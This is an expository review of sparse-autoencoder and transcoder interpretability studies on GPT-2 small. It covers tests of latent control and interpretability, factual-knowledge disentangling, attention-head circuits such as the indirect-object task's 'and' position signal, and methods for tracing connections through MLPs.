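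The control test edits one attribute and checks whether the model predicts the same next token as it does with the real activation from a sentence that differs only in that attribute. With an autoencoder, the test allows two changes, usually removing one latent and adding another, and uses the pair that brings the activation closest to the target. It also measures how much of the original reconstruction the edit removes, because an autoencoder could have a separate latent for every combination of names and order. Swapping one such latent would produce the right answer but replace the whole description instead of one attribute.

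The third comparison, interpretability, uses the F1 score, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Mary is the indirect object in 60 sentences, and a latent fires on 40 of them and on 10 other sentences. Its precision is 40/50, its recall is 40/60, and its F1 score is 0.73. Makelov and colleagues usually treat a score above 0.8 as a clear interpretation. The supervised vectors score 1 by construction.

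### Autoencoders trained on the task and on general text

The supervised dictionary did well on both approximation and control, so a simple description of these activations exists. Makelov and colleagues then tested autoencoders they had trained for the same heads, some with sentences from the task and others with OpenWebText.

Ordinary autoencoders with an L1 penalty approximated the activations well when trained on the task, but not when trained on general text. In the control test, even the task-trained ones were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer kinds, TopK autoencoders with three active latents and gated autoencoders, came close to it. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. An autoencoder whose decoder directions stayed at their starting values did much worse, so the directions learned in training were useful.

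The autoencoders trained on general text did worst at control, and researchers had to change many latents to get a noticeable effect. Many of these autoencoders' latents still had clear interpretations, with F1 scores above 0.8. A researcher could therefore find a latent that reliably marks a name but be unable to change the name by editing one or two latents.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text. The general autoencoders all used the ordinary L1 penalty, between 20% and 90% of their latents were dead, and Makelov and colleagues didn't tune them exhaustively. They did test general TopK autoencoders on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. Changing up to eight latents there still had less effect than the supervised vectors.

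The good results also come from an easy case, because sentences built from a few templates vary in few ways, and an autoencoder trained only on them has little to represent besides those variations. In the year-range task that Huang and Hahn also used, exchanging two task-trained latents gave the right prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% when nothing was changed. These results show that autoencoders can recover variables the model uses. They are weaker evidence about Bloom's dictionaries, which cover all kinds of text and the whole residual stream.

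### Missing and divided variables

Makelov and colleagues knew what to look for, so they could also identify what the autoencoders had missed. One name-mover head's attention depends on both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties, autoencoders trained on this head's activations had latents for up to 85% of indirect-object names but never more than about 10% of subject names, even with the lower F1 threshold of 0.5.

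The vectors for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the indirect-object part of the activations, the autoencoders learned latents for more subject names. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which the two sets of vectors differed only in length. A variable that matters to the model can therefore have almost no latents of its own because another variable in the same activation has longer vectors.

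The order of the names has only two possible values, but the autoencoders often split it among ten or more latents, each active on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. These latents were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict. In an artificial example with two overlapping clusters of points, using many latents gave a lower training loss than using one per cluster, whatever the L1 coefficient. The training objective can therefore cause this kind of split, and agreement between seeds would not reveal that.

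The tests depend on the chosen attributes. An autoencoder might describe names by gender plus a small correction, or by overlapping groups, and still be useful. Makelov and colleagues therefore judge the effects of edits instead of requiring latents to match their vectors. Their choice of attributes is not arbitrary, since another natural choice, based on the first, second and third names in the sentence, reconstructed the activations poorly.

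### Changing a city's country but not its continent

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested whether the public autoencoders represent a city's country in one set of latents and its continent in another. It used RAVEL, the benchmark that Bussmann and colleagues used for their Tokyo experiment.

GPT-2 small predicts few such facts correctly, so each prompt begins with five examples, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada". Chaudhary and Geiger kept only the 40 cities whose names are single tokens and whose country and continent the model predicts correctly. For every pair of cities, they replaced the values of some latents at the first city with those latents' values at the second. If the chosen latents carry only the country, giving Toronto the values for Tokyo should change the model's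 answer for Toronto's country to Japan but leave its answer for the continent as North America.

A training procedure selected which latents to exchange using 70% of the 3,200 swaps, and another 20% were held back for testing. The score is the average of the accuracy in changing the intended fact and the accuracy in preserving the other.

They also applied the procedure to two other sets of units. The baseline is the individual numbers in the residual stream, which they call neurons. The upper bound is distributed alignment search, which uses the correct answers to learn a rotation of the stream that separates the two facts. In each cell below, the first score is for changing the country and the second is for changing the continent.

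| Units | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
| OpenAI's TopK autoencoder | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom's autoencoder | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
| End-to-end autoencoder (Braun and colleagues) | 54 / 52 | 44 / 39 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 |

OpenAI's autoencoder performs about as well as the neurons, and the others do worse. The gaps of one to three points between OpenAI's autoencoder and the neurons are too small to interpret, because the test set has only a few hundred swaps per direction and reuses the same 40 cities. The gap of more than 20 points to the upper bound is much too large to be noise.

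The neurons are also a weaker baseline than a score of 72 suggests. The procedure exchanged about 88% of them to change the country, but only about 12% to change the continent. Exchanging all of them would always change the country, but would give the right continent only when both cities are on the same one. Exchanging none would also give the right continent only in that case. The neurons' continent accuracy was 46% to 49%, about what one would expect if nearly half the pairs share a continent and the neurons barely separate country from continent. OpenAI's autoencoder had similar accuracies, so matching the neurons is not much of a success.

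### Is the autoencoder at fault?

GPT-2 small's weak knowledge limited the number of cities, but it can't explain these low scores. The upper bound shows that the model represents the two facts in separable directions for the remaining cities.

Reconstruction error explains part of the result, especially for Bloom's autoencoder. Before any swap, when Bloom's reconstruction replaced the city's activation at layer 1, the model still recalled only 56% of the countries and 47% of the continents. With OpenAI's reconstruction, it still recalled 95% of both. A low score for Bloom's autoencoder therefore doesn't show how well its latents separate the facts.

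Chaudhary and Geiger may also have misapplied Bloom's autoencoders. They report a squared error of more than 530,000 for Bloom's layer 10 autoencoder, about 160 times that of OpenAI's, although Bloom had found that it explains 91% of the variance. Prompt length isn't the cause, since the prompts are well under 128 tokens. They read the residual stream one layer too late, but Yin and Yu did the same at layer 6 with only modest damage, so some further mismatch in the activations seems likely.

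At layer 1, the end-to-end version that also matches later layers reportedly preserved no more than 1% of the model's knowledge, yet it gave the right country more than 80% of the time after the swaps. The two figures are unlikely to describe the same procedure.

The results for OpenAI's autoencoder are harder to dismiss, because its reconstructions preserved most of the model's knowledge about the cities. Makelov and colleagues had success with TopK autoencoders, but under different conditions. They trained the autoencoders only on the task's own sentences, chose new latents for each edit, and left the unreconstructed part of the activation in place. Chaudhary and Geiger required one set of country latents to work for every city. A latent for Tokyo as a whole could pass a test that allows new latents for each edit but fail Chaudhary and Geiger's, because it carries the country and the continent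 together.

The city test has since become part of a standard benchmark. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, scores generally rise with the number of active latents, and Matryoshka autoencoders do best among dictionaries of about 65,000 latents with 40 to 200 active. Because the result depends on the kind of autoencoder and its sparsity, a low score for one release does not show that all autoencoders do badly.

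### Eighty-three concepts at layer 8

To find a known concept in a dictionary, researchers usually estimate the concept's direction and look for the latent with the closest decoder direction. But the encoder determines when a latent fires, so a latent can have a matching decoder direction and never fire on the concept. Bal (2026) calls such matches causally inert in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*.

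Bal first demonstrated the problem in a toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. Some pairs of features point in opposite directions, say (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the autoencoder gives each pair a single latent. If the latent points along (1, 0), its cosine similarity is 1 with the first feature and −1 with the second. Researchers often ignore the sign, so both count as perfect matches. But the latent can't detect the second feature, because that feature gives the encoder a negative value, which ReLU turns into zero. The latent can still be used to steer the network, since setting it to a negative value by hand produces the second feature.

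In a good autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matches were inert for this reason. Bal also reports 77% for a poor autoencoder, in which the nearest latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features. That figure is misleading because only about 11% of the features had a latent above Bal's threshold of 0.90. In a later run, 18 features passed the threshold, and 3 of their latents (17%) were inert.

Bal then audited Bloom's layer 8 autoencoder with 83 concepts, from astronomy and law to beekeeping and glassblowing. For each concept, Bal wrote eight sentences about it and eight about other things, averaged the final-token activations in each set, and took the difference between the averages as the concept's direction. This estimate is rough, so Bal lowered the threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts had a latent above that threshold, and one of those latents never fired on its concept's sentences.

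One in seven is 14%, but an exact 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 58%, so the audit gives almost no information about how common inert matches are. "Never fired" refers only to the final tokens of eight sentences, so a beekeeping latent that fires on "hive" in the middle of a sentence would appear inert. The dictionary may still contain the other 76 concepts, even though no match was found for them, because sixteen sentences give a noisy direction in 768 dimensions.

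Bal also intervened on the seven latents and compared the effect on words related to each latent's concept with the effect on words for the other concepts. A ratio of 1 means the two effects were equal. The median ratio was 1.63 for removing the latent (95% interval 0.05 to 5.34) and 2.23 for steering with it (0.69 to 3.54). Both intervals include 1, so even the latents that matched may have had no specific effect.

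The audit's more surprising result is that a few latents were each the closest match for several unrelated concepts. Latent 14,149 was the closest for eight, including astronomy, cryptography and law, and three others were the closest for five, five and four. Together, the four latents matched 22 concepts, not the "dozens" in Bal's summary, and some of the similarities were as low as 0.30. Still, this is far more overlap than chance would produce with 24,576 latents, and the same latents recurred in smaller sets of 33 and 48 concepts.

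Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions for these concepts, but leaves other explanations open. One plausible explanation is the way the sentences were written. If the sentences about a concept tend to differ from the others in style or in how they end, every estimated direction will contain some of that difference, and the same latent will match it. In one version, Bal added sentences about countries, all written from a fixed template, and the overlap increased. A single-author audit of one layer can't settle the question, though shuffling the sentences between concepts would help.

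### Looking for latents that predict mistakes

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 indirect-object sentences and looked for latents in Bloom's layer 8 dictionary that fire differently when the model fails. The model gave the right name in 239 cases and failed in the other 61. After a strict correction for testing 24,576 latents, 146 differed significantly between successes and failures.

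The strongest latent was 17,491, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. It responded to the word "keys" in sentences where one person gives another "the keys", although Neuronpedia's labels for it refer to encryption and security keys. The model failed on 42 of the 45 "keys" sentences (93%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether the model confuses door keys with cryptographic ones and whether this disrupts its handling of names. When they removed the latent's contribution at every token, the number of correct answers on the 45 sentences fell from three to two, so removing the latent does not make the difficult sentences easier, even though it marks them.

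They also used a simple classifier to predict failures from the activations, and measured how often it ranked a random failure above a random success, where guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.927 with the best 100 latents and 0.929 with the unprocessed residual stream, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.023 respectively across five splits of the data. The autoencoder therefore did not improve prediction, though it made the signal easier to name.

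Finally, they generated five sets of sentences with different random seeds. The failure rate with "the keys" was between 75% and 93% in every set, but latent 17,491 ranked first in only one. The three latents that ranked first in the other runs had nearly the same effect size as it did in the original run, so small differences between the sets could easily change the order. Without the "keys" sentences, only five latents remained significant, which suggests that most of the 146 were marking that word.

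The failures may not be mistakes about names. Wang and colleagues compared only the logits of the two names, and by that measure GPT-2 small is almost always right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the model's first word to be the right name, so continuing "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the police", counted as a failure even if the model gave Mary a higher logit than John. On their own sentences, Makelov and colleagues measured about 91% accuracy by the stricter rule and 99% when comparing only the two names. The audit is good evidence that the choice of object changes the model's next word, but weak evidence about why the indirect-object circuit fails.

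### Latents that mark a name without controlling it

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar gap between detecting and controlling. Munigety trained a small autoencoder on layer 9 activations from 2,000 indirect-object sentences with 16 names. Every name had a latent that fired strongly when that name was the indirect object and weakly when it was the subject.

Removing one of these latents lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 when the answer was the name that latent concerned, and had almost no effect otherwise. Removing 15 at once lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still preferred the right name in 98% of sentences. The drop was small partly because most of the latents concern different names, so removing 15 takes away little more than one relevant latent per sentence. The model also has backup heads, which can compensate.

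In sentences of the form "it was John who handed a drink to", the latents still fired strongly, but removing one lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.42, compared with 0.89 in the original wording. Munigety also reports that the most selective latents had the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This correlation is based on only ten latents and has a 95% interval of roughly −0.88 to 0.11, so there may be no such relationship.

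### Attribution scores and sentiment

Intervening on every latent in a large dictionary takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like a faster way to find the ones that matter. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among its inputs. For a linear classifier, a latent's SHAP score is the classifier's weight for it multiplied by the difference between its activation and its average activation. A latent with a weight of 0.5, an activation of 3 and an average activation of 1 scores 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.

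Researchers trained classifiers to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the latents of OpenAI's v5 autoencoder for layer 7. A linear classifier was right 76% of the time, and a small neural network 74%. They then computed SHAP scores, which estimate how much each latent contributes to a classifier's predictions, over 2,000 other reviews. To test which latents affect GPT-2 small itself, they strengthened each of 116 frequently active latents at the last token and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The comparison run also used the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction error did not affect the result.

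The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects. The "size" column ignores whether an effect is positive or negative.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weight in the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

Only the correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP therefore weakly indicates which latents matter, but not whether they make the model more positive or more negative. With 116 latents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.26 is roughly 0.08 to 0.42. When Xie and Al-Moubayed instead drew random samples of 20 latents, no correlation remained significant after correction across the samples. For the neural network, SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed much more closely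 with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they have found the right latents.

Averaging scores over many reviews may hide what a latent does in a particular review. In 100 reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared the averaged scores with scores for each individual review, using only the latents active in that review. With the linear classifier, the individual scores correlated at 0.14 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. The individual scores were no better than the averaged ones at predicting the size of the effect.

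Part of the problem is that SHAP explains the classifier, whereas the interventions measure GPT-2 small's word predictions. A latent can help a classifier recognise a positive review without making the model more likely to predict "wonderful". These predictions are also an imperfect measure of sentiment. The preference for "wonderful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the 100 sentences from which Xie and Al-Moubayed removed a sentiment word, and in 70% of the 100 to which they added a positive or negative clause. Because this measure is noisy, even a perfect attribution method would not achieve a perfect correlation.

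They also tested whether SHAP could pick out the latents whose activations had changed in the same sentences. It scored 0.79 for added clauses and 0.52 for removed words, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. Position could also explain the difference, because they read the latents only at the last token. The added clause always comes at the end of the sentence, while a removed word can come from anywhere in it. Adding the clause at the beginning instead would distinguish between the two explanations.

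## Circuits traced with attention-output autoencoders

A residual-stream latent that affects the model's answer doesn't show which part of the model produced it, because the stream holds only a running total of the parts' outputs. To trace a circuit, researchers need to know which heads wrote a piece of information and which earlier tokens it came from. The autoencoders that Kissane and colleagues trained on attention layers can help with both.

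### Dividing a latent among the heads

Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers per token. A linear map then mixes all 768 numbers into one vector, which the model adds to the stream. Kissane and colleagues trained on the numbers before this mixing, so every decoder direction consists of 12 slices, one per head. They measure each head's share of a latent by the length of its slice, d_k:

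share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / (sum of the lengths of all 12 slices)

If one slice has length 0.8, another has length 0.6 and the rest are zero, the two heads have shares of 57% and 43%. This is a rough guide, since the linear map may amplify one head's output more than another's.

A second measure, direct feature attribution, divides up a latent's activation on a particular text. Before the ReLU, and ignoring offsets, the activation is a sum with one term for each head and source token:

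term = attention weight × (encoder slice · value vector)

The value vector is what the head copies from that token. If a head gives 80% of its attention to "Mary" and 20% to "store", and their value vectors score 5 and 1 against the encoder slice, then "Mary" contributes 4 and "store" contributes 0.2. The calculation takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what the head copied but not why the head attended to "Mary".

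The same arithmetic can trace contributions further back, because Bloom's autoencoders split the residual stream at the source token into latents, and earlier attention layers contribute to those latents. Kissane and colleagues released a tool that does this for any prompt. In "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", a layer 3 latent active on "She" traces back to "anda", the second token of "Amanda". One of Bloom's latents for names ending in "anda" and another for "Amanda" that promotes last names contribute to it there.

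The trace stops at every MLP because the calculation can't pass through the MLP's non-linear function. In another example, "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", the tool leads back through "is" to a latent for words that follow "Dave". But the largest contribution along the way came from the layer 5 MLP (3.14), compared with 2.61 from the attention layer that contains the "Dave" latent. At "is", the part of the activation that Bloom's autoencoder did not reconstruct also contributed more than any single latent.

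### Fidelity and families of latents

On average, 3 to 21 latents are active on each token, depending on the layer. Replacing the attention outputs with their reconstructions recovers 76% to 99% of the loss, measured relative to zeroing those outputs. These percentages are not comparable with those for the residual stream, because zeroing the residual stream does much more damage. Kissane and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the loss itself.

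Two of the researchers rated 30 random live latents per layer and found a clear pattern in 80% of them overall. The share ranged from 60% at layer 8 to 97% at layers 0, 2 and 4. With so few latents per layer, the differences between layers are uncertain; the 95% interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77%.

All the models studied had three families of latents. Induction latents predict that a particular token will come next because it followed the same word earlier in the text. Local-context latents stay active for a short stretch, such as a question beginning with "Which", and high-level context latents stay active throughout a text on a topic such as pets.

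The most careful check of a single latent comes from a two-layer model. After "blackboard" had appeared in a text, the latent fired on the next "black" and promoted "board", but it stayed inactive when "board" was the obvious next token for another reason. When Kissane and colleagues removed the latent, 82% of the resulting rise in loss came from places where "board" was the next token. About 5% of that autoencoder's live latents seemed to do the same for other tokens. If a model has a separate induction latent for each token in its vocabulary, a dictionary would have to be very large to include them all.

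In GPT-2 small they also found latents for repeated tokens, for the next item in a sequence of numbers or dates, and for names that have already appeared. Other latents suppress a word used earlier. Earlier researchers, using other methods, had often linked the heads with the largest shares of these latents to the same task. For example, the name latents belong mainly to heads 9.9 and 9.6 (heads 9 and 6 of layer 9), two of the name movers in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced.

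### A survey of all 144 heads

Robert Krzyzanowski, one of the team, examined every head in GPT-2 small by looking at the ten latents in which it had the largest share. In layers 0 to 3, the latents mostly concern single tokens, pairs of tokens and short phrases. They become more abstract up to about layer 9, where some heads specialise in topics such as health and discrimination. In the last layer they mostly return to grammar. Some of the roles were new, such as that of head 8.1, which seems to copy prepositions from earlier in the text.

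In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten latents examined were closely related. Another 8 heads had only one or two exceptions, 4 had two clear groups, and the remaining 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the heads do more than one job.

That figure counts the eight heads with one or two stray latents as having several jobs. If those latents are autoencoder errors, the share falls to 85%. The figure also depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten latents for head 5.10 track the topic of the text, but Krzyzanowski classed the head as mixed because some of the topics were unrelated. But ten latents are few, so a head that looks specialised may have other roles further down the list. The survey is better evidence that most heads do several things than it is for any exact percentage.

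The latents for head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8… Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. To test this without an autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues built a set of texts for each job and removed the layer 10 heads one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both sets.

The survey covers only latents that depend mainly on one head. Several heads can produce a latent jointly, as three heads did for the "Which" latent in the two-layer model. Writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, Anthropic researchers still listed the extent of superposition across a layer's heads as an open question.

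### Two induction heads that match different lengths

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" has occurred and "A" appears again, the head attends to "B" and makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. GPT-2 small has several such heads, including two in layer 5, and it was unclear why the model needs more than one.

The latents for head 5.1 fired mostly where at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier passage, while one matching token was enough for those of head 5.5. This suggested that the two heads respond to matches of different lengths. Kissane and colleagues checked this on random repeated tokens by measuring how strongly each head attended to the token that should come next. For head 5.1, the average attention rose from below 0.3 when one token matched to above 0.7 when the match was longer. For head 5.5, it was about 0.7 with only one matching token.

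They also took real passages with long matches and replaced a token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43. Anyone can check this difference between the heads without the autoencoders, which makes it one of the more durable findings in this literature. It doesn't explain the model's other induction heads, in layers 6 and 7.

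Work that doesn't use autoencoders also fits this account. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) estimated each head's average behavior on each pair of tokens across a large body of text. They used these averages to predict a head's output from the tokens in a text, ignoring their order, and measured how far the actual output was from the prediction. They then gave GPT-2 small 500 passages of 128 tokens, each repeated once. When the repetition began, this gap grew more for head 5.1 than for any other head.

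A head that needs long matches should behave this way, because long matches are rare until the second copy, where almost every token has one. Head 5.5 can already respond to single repeated words in the first copy. Adler and colleagues did not vary the match length in this test, so it supports the distinction only indirectly. They also report that ranking the heads by their average departure on ordinary text identifies the known in-context heads, and that further analysis confirms those heads' documented roles.

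### What the position signal contains

Wang and colleagues had left open how the S-inhibition heads of the indirect-object circuit encode the position of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues first checked which layers their autoencoders could help with. Replacing the attention outputs with their reconstructions in any one of layers 1 to 6 left the average logit difference roughly unchanged, but in layers 0, 7 and 8 it fell noticeably.

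Although the logit difference rose in the last layers, the reconstructions were probably damaging the model, because its output probabilities as a whole had moved far from the original. Kissane and colleagues suspect that these autoencoders lack latents for the negative name movers, which normally lower the correct name's logit. The researchers could therefore study how the model detects the repeated name, but not the whole circuit.

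The researchers set each active latent in layer 5's output at the second "John" to zero in turn. Hundreds of latents fired there on at least one sentence, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed. The same three stood out when the researchers changed only what the S-inhibition heads receive from layer 5.

Which latents mattered most depended on the order of the names. Latents 7,515 and 27,535 mattered most in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the repeated name first appears before "and". Latent 44,256 mattered most when the sentence began "When Mary and John" instead. Judging by the texts that activate them, all three latents fire on repeated tokens. The first two seem to fire only when the earlier occurrence came before "and", and latent 44,256 only when it came after.

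This led to the hypothesis that the position signal records which side of "and" the name was on. An induction head's attention would not reveal this, because the head attends to the token after the first "John" in either case. The hypothesis also explains why Wang and colleagues saw no effect when they added text at the start of the sentence, since the name stays on the same side of "and".

Kissane and colleagues also tested the hypothesis without using the latents. They ran the model on an altered sentence, took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. One alteration changed all the names and added text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The other alterations only replaced "and". In the table, 100% is the normal logit difference, and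 0% is the logit difference with these outputs set to zero.

| Change to the sentence | Logit difference retained |
|---|---|
| New names and added text, "and" kept | 93% |
| "and" becomes "plus" | 68% |
| "and" becomes "with" | 47% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | 44% |
| "and" becomes a comma | 35% |
| "and" becomes "besides" | 33% |
| "and" becomes "including" | 29% |

The 93% result rules out an important role for the name itself, its absolute position or its distance from the second occurrence. It doesn't show that "and" matters, because the altered sentences also keep the order of the names, and the signal might only encode whether a name comes first or second. The replacements provide evidence that "and" does matter, since most of them lose more than half of the effect even though they keep the order too.

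Kissane and colleagues go further and say that the side of "and" alone determines the signal. The replacements don't quite support this, since between 29% and 68% of the effect remains without the word. "Plus", which is close to "and" in meaning, preserves the most. Most of the replacements also change the grammar, so the two names no longer form an ordinary pair. GPT-2 small may respond to two names being joined as a pair, which "and" usually marks.

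Latent 7,803 of layer 3, one of the paper's own latents that also matters for the task, fires on repeated tokens that earlier stood next to "and", "or" or "&". This also suggests something broader than "and". The latent's published label describes tokens that came before the conjunction, but in the examples they nearly always came after it.

Kissane and colleagues credit other researchers who independently noticed the role of "and". Ge and colleagues also found latents related to "and" in this task, and Keith Wynroe made similar observations.

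### How later heads use the signal

Kissane and colleagues then followed the signal from one S-inhibition head, 8.6, to one name mover, 9.9. The name mover computes its attention scores by comparing a vector at the end of the sentence with a vector at each earlier token. They split the first vector into the layer 5 latents that head 8.6 had passed on, and the second into Bloom's layer 9 latents, so each pair of latents has its own contribution to the attention score.

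Eight pairs of latents explained 62% of the variation in the score for the second of the two names over 100 sentences. The pairs combine four layer 5 latents for position relative to "and" with two of Bloom's latents that fire on names after "and". All pairs involving unreconstructed parts of the activations together explained only about 15%.

These pairs lower the score for John in sentences with "Mary and John", as the name "S-inhibition" suggests, but raise the score for Mary in sentences with "John and Mary". The head-level account had described these heads as turning attention away from the repeated name, so it was incomplete for half of the sentences. The practical difference may be small, because the ratio of the attention on two tokens depends only on the difference between their scores. Raising Mary's score by 1 changes this ratio as much as lowering John's by 1.

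This part of the analysis is less well supported than the work on "and". It covers a single route between two heads, and the researchers did not test whether changing the eight pairs would redirect the name mover's attention.

### Finding the heads with discrete codes

Kissane and colleagues started from a known circuit and studied what its heads transmit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) instead used autoencoders to find a circuit's heads, training a small one for each task rather than using a shared dictionary.

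Their method compares sentences that require the circuit with similar ones that don't. For the indirect-object task, the comparison sentences introduce a third name, as in "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Andrej gave the model to", so neither of the first two names is clearly right. They average each head's output over all tokens in a sentence and train an autoencoder with 200 latents on just ten sentences. For each head and sentence, they keep only the index of the strongest latent, which they call a code.

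A head's score is the share of its codes that occur only in sentences requiring the circuit. For example, a head might produce codes 3, 17 and 40 on those sentences and codes 3 and 52 on others. Two of its four distinct codes, 17 and 40, occur only in sentences requiring the circuit, so it scores 0.5. Heads that score above a threshold form the predicted circuit. This method takes seconds, whereas ACDC, an established method that removes connections one by one, takes hours. The scoring method also found two negative name mover heads that ACDC tends to miss.

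O'Neill and Bui tested the predicted circuit of 40 heads by replacing the outputs of all other heads with their outputs on sentences with the repeated name swapped. These replacements push the model towards the wrong name, so the scale runs from −3.55 to 3.55.

| Heads left unchanged | Number | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| All | 144 | 3.55 |
| None | 0 | −3.55 |
| Circuit of Wang and colleagues | 26 | 4.11 |
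| Circuit of O'Neill and Bui | 40 | 3.62 |
| Random heads | 40 | −2.23 |

The comparison with random heads shows that the method selects relevant heads, although the random heads apparently came only from outside the predicted circuit. O'Neill and Bui describe their circuit as improving on the full model because its value of 3.62 is higher than the full model's 3.55.

A faithful circuit reproduces what the model does, so a score above the model's is as much an error as a score below it. Suppose some heads raise the logit difference by 5 and others lower it by 1.5, so the model scores 3.5. A circuit that leaves out the opposing heads scores 5 because it is missing part of the mechanism. A circuit can also match the model's average score and still be wrong on individual sentences. If the model scores 3.5 on each of two sentences, a circuit that scores 1 on one and 6 on the other has the same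 average.

The score also depends on what replaces the other heads. With the averages that Wang and colleagues had used, their 26 heads scored below the full model, but the same heads scored above it in O'Neill and Bui's test.

The choice of 40 heads also relied on the known answer, because O'Neill and Bui set the threshold to best match the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. The best threshold was about the same for the year-range task, so it might also work for tasks whose circuits nobody has traced. But the codes have no descriptions, and averaging over tokens removes the information about where in the sentence a head acts. The method can therefore help researchers choose which heads to study, but it can't be used to test the findings about "and".

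On the year-range task, the predicted circuit put 76.5% more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, close to the full model's 77.0%. It included several heads in layers 10 and 11, although Hanna and colleagues had attributed those layers' contribution to MLPs. O'Neill and Bui's method considers only attention heads, so it could not have selected an MLP.

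## Circuits traced with transcoders

Kissane and colleagues' tracing tool cannot trace through MLPs, and O'Neill and Bui's method leaves them out. This is a large gap because MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters in each layer of GPT-2 small. In 2024, two groups tried to fill it with transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained to approximate an MLP's output.

### Why an MLP blocks the trace

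Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and a latent's direction usually affects many of them. Each neuron's output also depends on everything else in the residual stream. Suppose, as a slight simplification, that a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 3), where a and b come from two latents. The output is 0 when a is 2 and b is 0, but 1 when both are 2. The first latent has an effect only when the second is present, so no single number describes its connection to the latents after the MLP.

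*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the trouble this causes. By intervening on one text, a researcher might learn that a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP makes another latent fire after it. But the experiment wouldn't show whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether the first latent sometimes fires without the second. Averaging over many texts would help answer these questions but wouldn't explain any particular text.

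A transcoder reads the vector x that enters the MLP and predicts what the MLP will produce:

z = ReLU(Ex + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

Loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

These equations are almost the same as those for a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the MLP's output instead of the vector x. The transcoder still contains a ReLU, so it doesn't make the MLP linear. However, the non-linear step now happens inside individual latents, few of which are active at once and many of which a person can interpret. The connections between latents involve only multiplication and addition.

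### One latent's contribution to another

Let e be the encoder direction of a latent in a later transcoder, and x the stream that it reads. Before the ReLU, and ignoring a constant offset, the latent's activation is e · x. The stream is the sum of the token and position vectors and the outputs of all earlier attention layers and MLPs, so e · x is also a sum, with one term for each of these. If a transcoder imitates an earlier MLP well, the output of that MLP is roughly z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each z is a latent's activation and each d its decoder direction. Each earlier latent therefore contributes:

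contribution = z × (d · e)

If the earlier latent has an activation of 4.0 and the dot product is 0.3, it contributes 1.2. On a text where its activation is 1.0, it contributes 0.3. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights, so researchers can list a latent's strongest connections without running the model.

A strong connection doesn't guarantee that the later latent fires. If everything else adds up to −2.0, a contribution of 1.2 leaves the total at −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero. GPT-2 small also rescales the stream before every MLP, so the dot product doesn't quite capture the whole connection. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this rescaling as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the activations.

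The formula also extends to latents at earlier tokens, whose information has to pass through an attention head. If W is the linear map that the head applies to whatever it copies, the contribution is:

contribution = attention weight × z × (Wd · e)

An activation of 4.0, an attention weight of 0.5 and a dot product of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6. Like Kissane and colleagues' tool, the calculation takes the attention weights as given.

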